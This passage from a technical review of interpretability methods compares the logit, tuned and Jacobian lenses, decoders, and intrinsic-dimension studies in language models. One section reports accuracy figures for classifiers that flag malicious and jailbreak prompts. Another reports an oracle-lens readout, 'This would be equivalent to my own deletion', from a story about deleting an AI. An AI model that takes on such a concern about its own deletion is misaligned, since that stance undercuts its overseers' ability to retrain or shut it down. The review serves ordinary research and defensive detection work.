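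| 2, repelling | 83.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 11.3% |
| 10, attracting | 91.7% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 12, attracting | 90.4% | 69.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

They conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning. The layer-2 result is the strongest evidence for the claim about early magnets. Zeroing the magnets at layer 1 also lowered sentiment accuracy most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing.

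The late-layer result for parts of speech is doubtful. The study reports accuracy before any zeroing as 91.5% for parts of speech and 94.9% for sentiment, but the table makes sense only if these figures are swapped. With that correction, part-of-speech accuracy at layers 10 and 11 was exactly the same as without zeroing, both in the test on magnets and in the test on random tokens. Perhaps no tokens in those layers were strong enough magnets to be zeroed.

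The random tokens also differ from the early magnets because most of those magnets are function tokens. Zeroing function tokens that are only weak magnets would show whether the magnet pattern matters or BERT depends on function tokens in general.

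## Turning hidden states into words

Researchers had to work out which quantity to look for before they could find the counting curve. A lens doesn't require this, because its ranked list can contain words that nobody thought to test for. The contents of the list depend on how the lens relates hidden states to the model's output. The two oldest lenses estimate the next token, so they may miss information at a full stop that the model needs only later.

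### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It uses the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ without any correction for depth:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{\ell})\bigr)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning at layer $\ell$ as after the last layer. This is roughly true in late layers, where few updates remain, but much less true in early ones.

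The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues (2023) adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts both to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens better at predicting the next token, but it can hide the steps the model takes to reach that prediction.

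*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) compared the two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correct answer to one prompt was "red", which required first identifying Mars. The logit lens listed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens put "red" first from 38% depth onward, and "Mars" appeared lower in the list, if at all.

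In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix changed almost nothing, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector, which is the same for every token. A constant can improve predictions by favouring common words, but it contains no information about the hidden state.

### Letting the model decode its own hidden state

Patchscopes (2024), which Kaplan and colleagues used on split words, relies on the model itself as the decoder:

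$$h_j^{k}(\text{second prompt}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{first prompt})$$

For example, one could take the full stop's state from "Dave is nice." and insert it where a prompt asks the model to repeat a phrase. The continuation can be many tokens long, so it could contain the whole fact, unlike a ranked list of single tokens.

This method assumes that the later layers process the hidden state in the second prompt much as they did in the first. That may not hold when a full stop's state is inserted where a noun would normally appear. The second prompt can also supply the answer. If it is a question about what Dave is like, the model will probably produce an adjective whether or not the inserted state contains one. Inserting the states of full stops from unrelated sentences would show how often the model produces "nice" anyway.

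### The Jacobian lens

The Anthropic researchers developed a lens that also takes later tokens into account. It starts from a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final hidden state at position $t'$ changes when one coordinate of the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Attention passes such changes on, so $t'$ can be $t$ itself or any later position. The researchers average these matrices over positions and texts, then apply the usual unembedding:

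$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\bigr)$$

A word ranks high if slightly strengthening what the hidden state contains would make the model more likely, on average across texts, to produce that word now or later. The averaging is meant to keep a concept's general effect and discard effects specific to one text.

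The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$, and only 128 of them have $t' = t$. Those 128 can still have a large influence, because the residual connection carries a change straight to the final layer at the same position. At the final layer, no later token can depend on the hidden state, so $J_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the lens becomes the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effects at the second-to-last layer instead, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists.

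Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, and their reviews appeared together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why derivatives give different results from the tuned lens's fitted map. A fitted map captures whatever tends to follow from a concept, including the results of later computation. A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, which usually isn't enough to trigger that computation.

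Suppose "spider" is either absent from a hidden state (strength 0) or present (strength 1), and later layers add "eight" only if the strength of "spider" is above 0.5. Across many texts, "eight" appears exactly when "spider" does, so the tuned lens, which is a fitted map, learns to turn "spider" into "eight" and lists "eight". The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which measure the effect of tiny changes. A tiny change around 0 or 1 never crosses the threshold, so the derivative linking "spider" to "eight" is zero. The residual connection still links "spider" to itself, so the Jacobian lens lists "spider". Real networks rarely have such sharp thresholds, so the two lenses will differ less clearly.

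### What appears at each depth

In Sonnet 4.5, the lists from the Jacobian lens were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contained concepts related to the task, and the same word often stayed at the top across several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the lists showed predictions for the next token instead.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows a similar order in Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates how the Jacobian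 lens can reveal an intermediate step several layers before the logit lens does.

The noise in early layers may be a fault of the lens, since an averaged linear map replaces many more layers there. The Anthropic researchers therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they changed the proportions, the hidden state shifted gradually in early layers. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something therefore changes at that depth, but the researchers leave open whether earlier layers hold content that the lens can't read.

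### Swapping one word for another

Each vocabulary token has its own direction $v$ at each layer, given by its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To test whether the model uses what the lens lists, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two words in a hidden state. If $c_s$ and $c_a$ are the amounts of "spider" and "ant", the exchange comes to

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s)$$

If a hidden state contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap adds four times the difference between the two directions, which leaves 5 of "ant" and 1 of "spider". Everything outside these two directions stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, random swaps within a category produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku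 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether one representation serves several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps worked better with countries than in the full test overall, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials compared with 76 of 192. None of the 48 trials with number words succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes overall to 101. Failures were most common where the original word had been only weakly present in the readout.

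The lens directions for all tokens can together describe any hidden state, so the researchers define a narrower set, the J-space. It contains only vectors that are sums of a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space part of Sonnet 4.5's hidden states accounts for at most about 10% of their variance. Dehaene and colleagues point out that 25 words may represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several words often describe the same thing.

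To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers obtained concept vectors without the lens, split each into its J-space part and the remainder, and used each part for swaps. In the first test below, the model named an item it had chosen, and a swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five predictions. In the second, the model answered a two-step question, and the new answer had to rank first.

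| Test | Lens directions | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the naming test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, although the J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance and is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect for its size, but not that it accounts for most of the effect in the unmodified model. The last column is better evidence, since the remainder had little or no effect when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space.

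They also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. The Jacobian lens thus finds directions that only some tasks depend on.

### A partial replication

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a Jacobian averaged over only 25 texts. The Anthropic researchers had found that 10 were enough to beat the older lenses. Nanda's group could recover the intended word from misspelled text and from prompts in other languages. Swaps in the naming test had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says could be due to experimenter error or the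 weaker model.

The results on the two-step questions were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer was more effective than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda describes how a model could answer without a real intermediate step. For the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a direction for French things with one for capital cities and get "Paris". Swapping "France" would then work because "France" and "Paris" share the French direction. He thinks this is unlikely in Sonnet 4.5, where swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, but he suspects that the questions were too easy for the Qwen results to rule it out.

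Nanda accepts the main finding that these models keep intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and list others that aren't there, so he recommends using it more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them. He also warns that its errors matter more in interventions. Removing a direction that only roughly matches a concept removes just part of that concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also increases the error.

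The Anthropic researchers acknowledge several limits. Each direction corresponds to one token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words. They also can't make sense of some lists or predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

### What each lens measures at a full stop

After "Dave is nice.", the next token might be "He", "Fiona" or a line break. The logit and tuned lenses rank tokens by how likely they are to come next, so "nice" may not appear in their lists even if the full stop's hidden state contains it and later tokens copy it from there.

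In a related case from the Anthropic comparison, the researchers built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the hidden words in the two sets where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

Counting later tokens seems to explain much of this advantage. The researchers also built a present-only version of the Jacobian lens, which keeps only the pairs with $t' = t$ and blocks attention between positions. They consider the results broadly similar across versions. Nanda disagrees, saying that the present-only version recovered hidden words only slightly better than the logit lens. He adds that the test favours the logit lens because it counts a success at any layer. A hidden word often remains readable in late layers,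 where the logit lens works well. The present-only version may still be more useful in the middle layers.

Even the full Jacobian lens could miss a summary, because it reflects what hidden states do on average in ordinary texts. If the fact about Dave only helped the model choose between "Yes" and "No", the lens might not list "nice". The lists also don't show which words belong together. After "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey.", the list for the second full stop might contain all four content words without indicating who is grey.

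### Readouts at punctuation marks

The Anthropic study has several readouts from punctuation marks in Claude models.

| Position | Context | Words in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | The model has to name a sport it has chosen | "Soccer" |
| Line break after a 40-character line | The prompt asks for a silent count of characters | "forty", "39", "41" |
| Last full stop of the prompt | The reported outcome favours repeating a choice | "repeat", "continuation" |
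| Comma after "shark" | A list of animals has just begun | "whale", "fish", "ocean" |
| Comma in the model's own text | The model is about to invent a software bug | "panic" |

Most of these words neither predict the next token nor repeat the token before the mark. The full stop in the third row most impressed Nanda, who sees no good reason for it to represent "repeat" unless the model uses that later. When the researchers swapped the directions for repeating and switching, the model changed its choice. But their usual procedure for such reasoning tests swaps words at every token, so the result doesn't show that the information at the full stop mattered. To test that, one would have to swap only at the full stop, and then only at a neighbouring word for comparison.

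The comma in the list of animals shows why a readout isn't a record of the text. In lists of 80 related words, nearly all the words appeared in the commas' readouts within the first few items, including words that came later in the list. The model evidently represented the category, and the lens decoded it as many animal names. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the preceding words appeared at a given comma across all layers, and one or two at a single layer.

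Readouts can also leave out information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line width at line breaks. The new study tested Sonnet 4.5 on eleven passages with fixed-width lines. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the readouts. When a question asked for the line length, numbers appeared at many tokens. In one passage, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65 but didn't change where the model broke the line. The model therefore has a second representation of the length, which the lens doesn't show.

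When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whether the task was to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer to "French" in the naming task, but in the continuation task the model kept writing fluent Spanish. A word's presence in a readout therefore doesn't show that the task depends on it.

Nanda and his colleagues unexpectedly found that, in Qwen 3.6 27B, single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared much more often at punctuation than elsewhere. For example, they appeared at the line break after an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line", shortly before "song" or "poem". In Wikipedia text, they were strongest at paragraph breaks. Nanda considers this consistent with the idea that models summarise text at punctuation tokens.

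They then steered the model away from these phrases by subtracting their directions. The model became less likely to recognise puns or continue rhymes, but the test used only two hand-picked prompts for each task. For the puns, they steered at the punctuation and at the formatting tokens after it. Steering at any single position didn't work, and simply removing the directions mostly didn't either. The phrases also appeared after gibberish, so they may only indicate that the text is unclear. Nanda calls the results preliminary.

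### English words in readouts of other languages

Readouts from multilingual models often contain English words even when the text has none. In one Anthropic example, Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

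A simple calculation shows why the list alone can't establish this. Suppose a model is counting in German, and a lens at the comma after "drei" lists "four" in the middle layers and "vier" only near the end. Let $c$ be a direction of length 1 for the number four, independent of language, and let $e$ and $g$ be directions for English and German at right angles to it. Suppose the lens directions for the two words are

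$$v_{\text{four}} = 1.2\,(c + e), \qquad v_{\text{vier}} = c + g$$

If the hidden state is exactly $c$, "four" scores 1.2 and "vier" scores 1. The lens ranks the English word first because its unembedding vector is longer, even though the hidden state contains nothing English. Nanda suggests that common English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors. A German word might also be missing because the tokenizer splits it and the lens can list only single tokens.

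The swap doesn't settle the question either. It adds a multiple of the difference between two English directions. If both contain the same English component, that component cancels:

$$v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}} = (c_{\text{long}} + e) - (c_{\text{big}} + e) = c_{\text{long}} - c_{\text{big}}$$

The intervention then changes only the meaning shared by all languages, so it would work whether or not the model relied on English. A better test would compare English and Chinese directions of equal length, or change only the English component and see whether the answer gets worse.

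Nanda still thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that Claude represents concepts in English by default. He suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English, and the Chinese phrases in Qwen's readouts fit this.

### Decoders that produce phrases and sentences

To get beyond single tokens, the Anthropic researchers also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before $w$ would naturally come next. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$ and computed

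$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts leading to $w$ from the rest. In one text, the template lens found "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens found only "black". But like the tuned lens, it relies on correlation and sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. Even in the last layer, the next word was among its top ten only 67% of the time.

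The "oracle lens" produces whole phrases. One model is trained to generate several phrases for a hidden state, and a second, fixed model turns each phrase into a vector. The first model's reward increases with how closely a sum of these vectors matches the hidden state. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the hidden states' variance, after rescaling to give all directions equal weight. For code that changed a dictionary while looping over it, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

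At most tokens, the phrases resembled a continuation of the text. At full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they often commented on the situation instead. In a story where a company plans to delete an AI system, the phrase at the time stamp of the announcement was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from the same positions, it wrote only ordinary next words. They infer that hidden states at delimiters differ in kind from those at other tokens. This fits the idea that boundary tokens hold summaries, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and two of the nine prompts displayed show the best of five attempts. Another possible explanation is that continuations match the hidden state poorly where the next token is hard to predict or carries little meaning, so the oracle produces comments instead.

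Other researchers have trained decoders to answer questions about a hidden state or to describe it in sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes the description and a second rebuilds the hidden state from it. These autoencoders match hidden states much more closely than the oracle lens does, but they are also more likely to invent content, because the two models train together. If the first model always mentioned Paris when a hidden state contained a certain direction, the second could learn to restore that direction from the word "Paris", even when the text was about something else. The pair would then rebuild the state accurately from a false description. The oracle lens avoids this particular problem by keeping its second model fixed.

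So a close match to the hidden state is a poor measure of whether a description is true. The decoder is also a language model and can guess plausible details, much like the decoder that rebuilds a prefix. Nanda isn't confident enough in natural language autoencoders to trust case studies that treat their descriptions as correct. He also wouldn't expect the autoencoders' errors to be fully independent of the Jacobian lens's errors, because both methods rely on the structure of the model's embeddings.

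Researchers could test a decoder on punctuation by giving it only the hidden state of the full stop from each of two paired sentences, such as "Dave is nice." and "Dave is rude." A decoder that uses the information in that state should name the right adjective for each sentence, while one that guesses should do no better than it would with the hidden state of a full stop from an unrelated sentence.

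## Where geometry and decoded readouts agree and where they part

A lens turns one hidden state into a list of words. Intrinsic dimension describes how a whole set of hidden states is spaced, regardless of what they mean. Several researchers have tested whether intrinsic dimension and the lens's output change together. If they do, intrinsic dimension could show how certain a model is without any decoding.

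### Dimension and surprisal

Viswanathan and colleagues found the clearest link between geometry and prediction. They compared the logarithm of the token cloud's dimension with average surprisal across 2,244 texts. In all four models, texts with a higher dimension tended to be harder to predict, and the correlation was already present in the early layers. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on how many neighbours the dimension estimate used.

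The link is much less clear for clouds of the last tokens of many prompts. Earlier studies that Viswanathan and colleagues cite found correlations of 0.51 and 0.13 for OPT 6.7B with two estimators, and −0.46 across several models and text collections. Only the 0.51 correlation was statistically significant. Each data point in those studies was a whole collection of texts, so there were few data points.

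The proposed explanation for single prompts has three steps, all at the end of the network. First, the unembedding is a linear map, so the cloud of logits (the scores it gives to the vocabulary tokens) should have a similar dimension to the cloud of hidden states, and the two correlated at 0.98. Second, a higher dimension of the logits should go with a higher entropy, which measures how evenly the model divides the probability among tokens:

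$$S = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

In Llama 3 8B, the dimension of the logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy, which accounts for 36% of the variance. The average entropy was nearly equal to the average surprisal.

The third step holds only if the model's probabilities are about right. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. If the first token follows 90% of the time, the average surprisal is also 0.33. If each token follows half the time, the average surprisal is 1.20. On shuffled text, where a model can give a high probability to the wrong token, entropy and average surprisal could differ a lot.

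These steps don't explain why the correlation appears so early. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the dimension at each inner layer correlates with the dimension at the last layer at more than 0.6. But this doesn't guarantee an early correlation, because two variables that each correlate with a third at 0.6 can correlate with each other at anything from −0.28 to 1.

A property of the texts themselves may explain the correlation. A text that repeats phrases is easy to predict, and its hidden states may also vary in fewer ways. The texts came from a corpus with 22 kinds of sources, including scientific papers, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between kinds of text. Computing the correlation separately for each kind of source would test this.

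### A toy case for the link between dimension and entropy

The second step is the least obvious, and Viswanathan and colleagues support it with a simplified case. Suppose only $D$ tokens can come next, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = H_D - 1, \qquad H_D = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D}$$

where $H_D$ is the $D$-th harmonic number. With two tokens, the expected entropy is 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With $D = 10$ it is about 1.93, and with $D = 40$ about 3.28. These values correspond to choices among about 7 and 27 equally likely tokens. For large $D$, the expected entropy is close to $\log D - 0.42$, so it grows with the logarithm of the dimension. (The probabilities of $D$ tokens must add up to one, so strictly they have $D - 1$ free dimensions, but this matters little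 when $D$ is large.)

In this case, each new dimension adds a token that can receive probability, so the entropy has to rise. But a real model gives every vocabulary token a logit, whatever the dimension of the cloud. Its entropy depends on how large the logits are and where the cloud lies, and neighbour-based estimates of dimension measure neither.

Multiplying all the logits by five leaves the ratios between distances unchanged, so the estimated dimension stays the same. But if only two tokens have non-negligible probability and their logits differ by 1, the same multiplication reduces the entropy from 0.58 to 0.04 nats. If all the logits at every position were nearly equal, the entropy would be close to its maximum, about 11.8 nats for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, even if the small differences between them formed a one-dimensional cloud.

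A general proof would need assumptions about where trained models' logits lie. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for realistic cases.

### Dimension and the entropy of lens readouts

Viswanathan and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare dimension and uncertainty within individual layers. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the lens's readouts, averaged over all the tokens in each text. This entropy correlated with dimension at more than 0.5 from the early layers onward in the GPT-2 models and from the middle layers onward in the Pythia models.

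Llama and OPT showed no positive correlation until the late layers. Around layer 20 of 32 in Llama, the correlation was about −0.5, so texts with a high-dimensional cloud at that layer tended to have more confident readouts there, even though the model's final predictions for them were less certain.

Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible explanation is that a readout's entropy reflects both the model's uncertainty and how poorly the lens decodes the hidden state. If the lens works badly on code, for example, its readouts could have high entropy even on texts that the model later predicts easily. That would not explain why the GPT-2 and Pythia models behave differently.

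### Detecting malicious prompts

The malicious-prompt test also compared the two measures. A second classifier used the entropy of the tuned lens's readouts at each layer instead of the dimension. The main comparison covered prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and a second grouped shorter prompts by length. Each cell below gives the accuracy with dimension, then the accuracy with entropy.

| Tokens per prompt | Malicious | Jailbreak | Attack |
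|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 79% / 97% | 60% / 94% | 89% / 96% |
| 200–300 | 85% / 98% | 68% / 93% | 89% / 97% |
| 300–400 | 87% / 97% | 59% / 88% | 89% / 97% |
| 400–500 | 91% / 97% | 68% / 98% | 88% / 97% |
| 500–600 | 97% / 92% | not given | 97% / 88% |
| 500–1,000 (main comparison) | 94% / 96% | 92% / 65% | 90% / 98% |

For prompts of up to 500 tokens, entropy did better than dimension in every case. In the main comparison, however, dimension did better on the Jailbreak dataset, scoring 92% against 65% for entropy. Longer prompts could favour dimension, since estimating it requires many tokens, but they would not explain why entropy dropped from 98% to 65%.

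The figures may be in the wrong columns. Swapping them gives 65% for dimension and 92% for entropy, in line with the shorter prompts. The row for 500 to 600 tokens also looks reversed, since swapping its figures gives 92% and 97% for Malicious and 88% and 97% for Attack, almost the same as in the row above. If both swaps are right, entropy did better in every comparison, and the dimension profile loses its apparent success on Jailbreak, which also made it look far better than Llama Guard 3. The accompanying text doesn't show which order is correct, because it puts both methods at 90–95%, and one of them scores 65% in either order.

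The harmless and malicious texts in Attack came from different collections, so either classifier could have detected a difference in style rather than malicious content. Viswanathan and colleagues report that the dimension classifier also transferred well between datasets, especially when they trained it on Malicious or Attack. They call dimension and entropy complementary, but high accuracy for each doesn't show this. To show it, a classifier that used both would have to do better than the one that used entropy alone.

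### Dimension peaks and correct answers

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) compared dimension with logit-lens accuracy in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions. It measured the dimension of the cloud formed by the prompts' last-token representations, where the model has to name an option. In many cases, the dimension of the feed-forward outputs rose, peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The logit lens typically began to give the right option just after the peak.

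The task format may contribute to this pattern. Once a model has selected an option, its last tokens need to represent only a few possible answers, such as "A" or "B", so the cloud may well contract as the answers become readable. Joshi and colleagues also took the two measurements from different vectors. The dimension peaked clearly in the feed-forward outputs, but they applied the lens to the residual stream, where the dimension changed more smoothly.

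When Pythia models did arithmetic instead, the lens's accuracy began to rise where the residual stream's dimension reached a low point, not a peak. Across models, the dimension at the last layer correlated weakly with the models' accuracy, and the correlation disappeared among models that did better than the baseline. Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

### Three geometric phases

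Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, derived the geometry from a lens itself. They trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They write each lens as a correction to the hidden state:

$$\tilde h^{\ell} = h^{\ell} + A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell$$

If $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are zero, this is the logit lens. For each layer, the researchers took the $k$ directions of the hidden state to which $A_\ell$ responds most strongly. They then measured how well these directions agree with those of the next layer:

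$$\text{similarity}_\ell = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{r=1}^{k} \cos\theta_r$$

The $\theta_r$ are the angles between the two sets of directions after matching them as closely as possible. The similarity is 1 if both layers use the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are at right angles.

Across the layers, the similarity rose, stayed nearly level, then fell. To find the boundaries between these phases, Lombardo and colleagues split the curve at the middle layer and, in each half, chose the layer where the curve was furthest from a straight line joining that half's ends. They also measured the effective rank, roughly how many directions the hidden states fill, and how often each lens ranked the model's final prediction first.

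| | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Similarity of neighbouring layers | rises | nearly level | falls |
| Effective rank of hidden states | rises | stable | roughly constant |
| Tuned lens ranks the final prediction first | 20–35% | up to about 56% | rises further |
| Logit lens ranks the final prediction first | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

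In their interpretation, the model first adds many candidates for the next token, then raises one above the others, and finally writes it in the form the unembedding needs. The second phase takes up most of the extra layers in deeper models, growing by about 9 layers for every 10 added in the Qwen models and about 6 in the OLMo models.

The geometry and the readouts match only loosely. The tuned lens improves gradually through all three phases, without a jump at either boundary. The logit lens improves most in the third phase, when the effective rank of the hidden states hardly changes. In that phase, the updates that the layers add fall in rank but grow up to tenfold in size.

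The method would also find three phases in a curve that has none. If the similarity followed a smooth arch such as a parabola, the method would place the boundaries at 25% and 75% of the network's depth, not far from the observed 20% and 79%. The Qwen models are evidence against the phases being an artifact of this kind, because their first and third phases stay about the same length in deeper models, whereas an arch's would grow with depth. In the OLMo models, however, the first phase grew by 0.26 layers for each added layer, almost exactly the 0.25 that a parabola would produce.

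The fall at the end has another possible cause. The chosen directions are those where the lens has to correct the hidden state most, which aren't necessarily where the model stores its prediction. Near the last layer, the hidden state already suits the unembedding, so the lens has little to correct. The main directions of such a small correction may be mostly noise, which would differ from one layer to the next.

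Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene in the models, as they acknowledge, so they can't show that any phase does what its description suggests.

### What interventions add

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, did intervene, but on different models and tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B prompts such as "Two months from August is". They intervened at one layer at a time, changing either a word in the question or the state from which the model gives its answer. For instance, to change January into February, they added the difference between the two months' average hidden states, much as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes.

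Changing the month or the number in the question shifted the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while moving the last token's state towards another answer shifted it mainly in the last third. The same division appeared with days of the week and clock times.

The experiment gives two stages, while the lens study has three phases. The later stage starts somewhat earlier than the third phase, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to the boundary between the first two phases. Part of the division follows from the architecture, because information about the month must reach later tokens before the last layer, and the last token can't represent an answer until it has information from the question.

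Haim and McNamee also studied the hidden states of full stops alone. They took 1,000 short and 1,000 long Wikipedia passages, each ending with a full stop, and measured how evenly the variance of the final full stops' hidden states was spread over perpendicular directions. For full stops, this spread comes from context. It rose and then fell in the early layers, then stayed stable. It tended to be larger for normal passages than for shuffled ones, as in other clouds of last tokens.

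The distance between the representations of two full stops matched the difference between the model's predictions after them more closely in deeper layers. In late layers, the geometry of full stops therefore largely reflects what the model predicts will come next. The match is weaker in earlier layers, so full stops there may also hold other content, such as a summary of the sentence, but the weaker match doesn't show that they hold a summary.

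### Recoverable but invisible to a lens

Lombardo and colleagues applied the tuned lens and the logit lens to the same hidden states. In the first phase, the model's final prediction ranked first at 20–35% of positions with the tuned lens, but at about 1% with the logit lens. They conclude that the prediction is present from the first layers, in directions that the unembedding doesn't pick up.

Some of those predictions may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. After one layer, a hidden state still identifies its own token well, so a trained matrix can learn which token usually follows it, such as "Obama" after "Barack", even if the model has not yet computed anything about the next token. Training the same lens on the embeddings, before any layer has run, would show how much of the 20–35% comes from such pairs.

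*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) provides a second case, in models that process a mixture of text tokens and short units of recorded speech. The models were not trained to transcribe speech, yet the written form of a spoken word was often readable in their middle layers. The table shows how often the written form was among the top ten candidates at any layer during the spoken word, using natural recordings.

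| Model | Word | Logit lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama-3.2-3B | current | 72% | 89% |
| Based on Llama-3.2-3B | next | 27% | 57% |
| Based on Qwen2.5-3B | current | 41% | 88% |
| Based on Qwen2.5-3B | next | 17% | 57% |

The probes show almost no difference between the Qwen and Llama models in how well spoken words can be identified, whereas the logit lens identifies far fewer in Qwen. The probes had an easier task, because they chose among roughly 10,000 common tokens while the lens ranked the whole vocabulary, including the speech units. For the next word, the probes could also have learned which words tend to follow which, so the results for the current word are better evidence that the lens misses information.

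### Readable but unused

In the opposite mismatch, a lens shows something that the model doesn't use. The clearest example is still the word "Spanish", which appeared in the Jacobian lens's readouts but which Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't need to continue a Spanish passage. None of the geometric studies has a clean case of this mismatch.

In the month experiment, Haim and McNamee report that the hidden states have a decodable structure at every layer, although changing the starting month had little effect in the last third of the layers. By then, the model had probably already copied the month to later tokens and no longer needed the original. But they built their edits from averages of labelled hidden states and didn't apply a lens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lens would still have listed the month.

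Their failed edits to the last token in early layers are even weaker evidence. If that token doesn't yet represent an answer, the averages for two answers will be almost the same, and adding the difference between them will change little. The edits would then fail because the information is absent rather than unused.

### Changes of shape without a change in readout

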